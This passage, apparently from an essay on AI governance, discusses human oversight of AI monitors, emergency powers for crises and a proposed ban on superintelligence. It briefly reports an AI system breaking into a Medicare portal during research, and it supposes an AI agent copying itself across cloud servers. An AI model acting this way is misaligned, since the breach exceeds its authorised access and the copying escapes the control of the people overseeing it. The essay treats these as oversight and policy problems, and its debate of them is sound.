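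This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines are useful only after people have done the sensing. But people had already chosen the questions and defined what would count as an answer. In an unfamiliar situation, the hardest part may be noticing that a question needs asking. Before June 2026, few people would have thought to ask whether an AI system researching medical spending would break into a Medicare portal. A good forecaster also doesn't have to know why something will happen, but someone designing a probe needs at least some idea of what might influence it.

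The forecasting results also leave open who should decide what outcome to aim for. Even if an AI system could accurately predict how a town would react to a new factory, the residents would still be the right people to decide whether they wanted it. *Complex system management* (2025), a study of managers, found that most considered human oversight critical even though speed and lower costs seemed to make AI unavoidable. This finding doesn't establish that they are right. In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) warns that as systems get better at reaching measurable objectives, they could gradually erode people's collective ability to adapt.

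In AI safety, a better reason than the newsletter's to keep people in charge is that the system under examination might be misaligned, and a monitor built in a similar way could share its faults and miss the same warning signs. People therefore have to check the monitors, even if people are worse at monitoring. But they can't read billions of records, as OpenAI's delay in finding the Medicare breach showed. Machines could search everything and raise alarms, while people decide what to look for, examine random samples of what the machines classified as harmless, and control what happens next.

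### Acting first in a crisis

In the chaotic domain, somebody has to act before anyone understands the situation. Snowden and Rancati first check whether the organisation foresaw this kind of event and has a plan that fits it. If so, people follow the plan while watching for signs that it is the wrong one. If not, leaders immediately set what the guide calls "draconian constraints", hard limits with no exceptions that give them time to find out what is going on. Snowden and Rancati acknowledge that this may take an authoritarian act, which people tend to accept early in a crisis and resent later.

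Leaders then have to switch almost at once from making most of the decisions to coordinating small crews that make them locally. Snowden and Rancati prefer crews of four or five people with different roles. One crew keeps ordinary work going. Another, which they call the wrecking crew, includes mavericks and troublemakers who look for unintended consequences. A third keeps a journal during the crisis, because people later remember events in ways that suit them.

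Leaders also need independent reports. In an experiment the guide describes, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Snowden and Rancati want leaders to hear from people like the other 17% before the majority persuades them that they were mistaken.

Suppose copies of an AI agent are running on rented servers at several cloud companies and nobody knows how many there are. The cloud companies should act first, because they can disconnect a server within minutes and their contracts may already allow it. A regulator would need legal power to make every company search its servers and to suspend, for instance, all accounts opened in the past week. The wrecking crew would look for harm the suspension could cause, such as shutting down a hospital's booking system that runs on one of those accounts.

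A legislature has to grant that legal power beforehand, since the guide can't, and has to name the official who may use it and say what the official may not do. Otherwise the official will have to choose between acting illegally and spending hours consulting lawyers. Mengesha's registry would also help, because companies would know what the regulator was likely to order.

Snowden and Rancati recommend marking clearly when a crisis starts and ends, so that emergency measures don't drift into normal life. They also advise against constraints that are too rigid or last too long. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could confine people to their homes for a time but not indefinitely, and some moved to curfews, which were more flexible.

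A law could turn this advice into deadlines. For example, an emergency order might expire after 72 hours unless a court extended it, and after 30 days unless the legislature voted to keep it. The official who gained power from the emergency shouldn't decide when it is over. In the case of the copied agent, though, copies could be inactive, so a week without activity would be weak evidence that they were gone. The regulator could end the general suspension on schedule and continue a narrower search.

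### Prohibition

Emergency powers are useful only if people still have enough control to use them. Snowden and Rancati write that surviving some crises requires major sacrifices, "if survival is possible". Someone who believes that people could not recover from a failed test of superintelligence will want to prevent the test.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

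The case for such a ban is that an experiment with superintelligence might not meet the conditions for surviving failure. A misaligned superintelligence might leave people no time to respond and no way to undo the damage, and developers have no established way to show that test results from weaker systems would apply to it. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so the ban has to take effect earlier, which is the purpose of the list of precursor traits.

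A ban can also fit a strategy without a fixed end state, because it rules out one thing and leaves people free to try everything else. During the ban, researchers could study weaker systems until they were able to analyze more of the alignment problem. If the ban turned out to be unnecessary, a legislature could repeal it. The delay would have done harm, perhaps including deaths that new medicines would have prevented, but humanity could still correct the mistake.

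Several objections come from complexity theory itself. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats every regulation as a disturbance to the system it regulates, with effects that nobody can fully predict. It recommends steering the system away from harmful patterns and continually checking the results, rather than trying to eliminate risk. Developers would respond to a ban, and some might move abroad, work in secret, or redesign a system so that it lacked the listed traits but had the same abilities. Regulators would then know less about the most dangerous work than before.

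Snowden and Rancati warn that rigid constraints hold until conditions exceed what they were designed for, and then break catastrophically. If the computing power available to developers doubled every year during a six-year ban, the first system trained afterwards could use 64 times as much as the last one trained before the ban. Developers would skip the intermediate systems that supporters of iterative deployment expect to learn from.

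It is hard to write a definition broad enough to cover dangerous systems without also covering harmless ones. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The ban would also need to work outside the United States, but Chatham House reports that competition between the US and China has stalled talks on global AI governance.

These are good reasons to expect some organisations to evade a ban, but they don't make the forbidden experiment any safer. An imperfect ban could still be worth having if it greatly reduced the number of organisations able to run that experiment. Suppose each capable organisation independently has a 5% chance per year of building a prohibited system undetected. The chance that at least one does so each year is about 40% with ten organisations and about 10% with two. Controls on large concentrations of AI chips might therefore achieve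 more than a carefully worded definition of superintelligence, because they reduce the number of organisations that could try.

In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The ban would target the feedback that makes progress hardest to predict and leave most uses of AI alone. But METR estimates that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so the law would have to specify how much AI assistance is allowed. A limit on fully automated research would be easier to define, though a company could satisfy it by having an employee approve every step without reading it.

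Like an emergency order, a prohibition should state what would end it. Legislators could require developers to predict the behaviour of several successive permitted models, with independent testers checking each prediction, before anyone could apply to build a more powerful one. Without such a condition, opponents of a ban can only work towards repeal, and the ban may end because the political mood has changed rather than because anyone has learned how to make the experiment safe.
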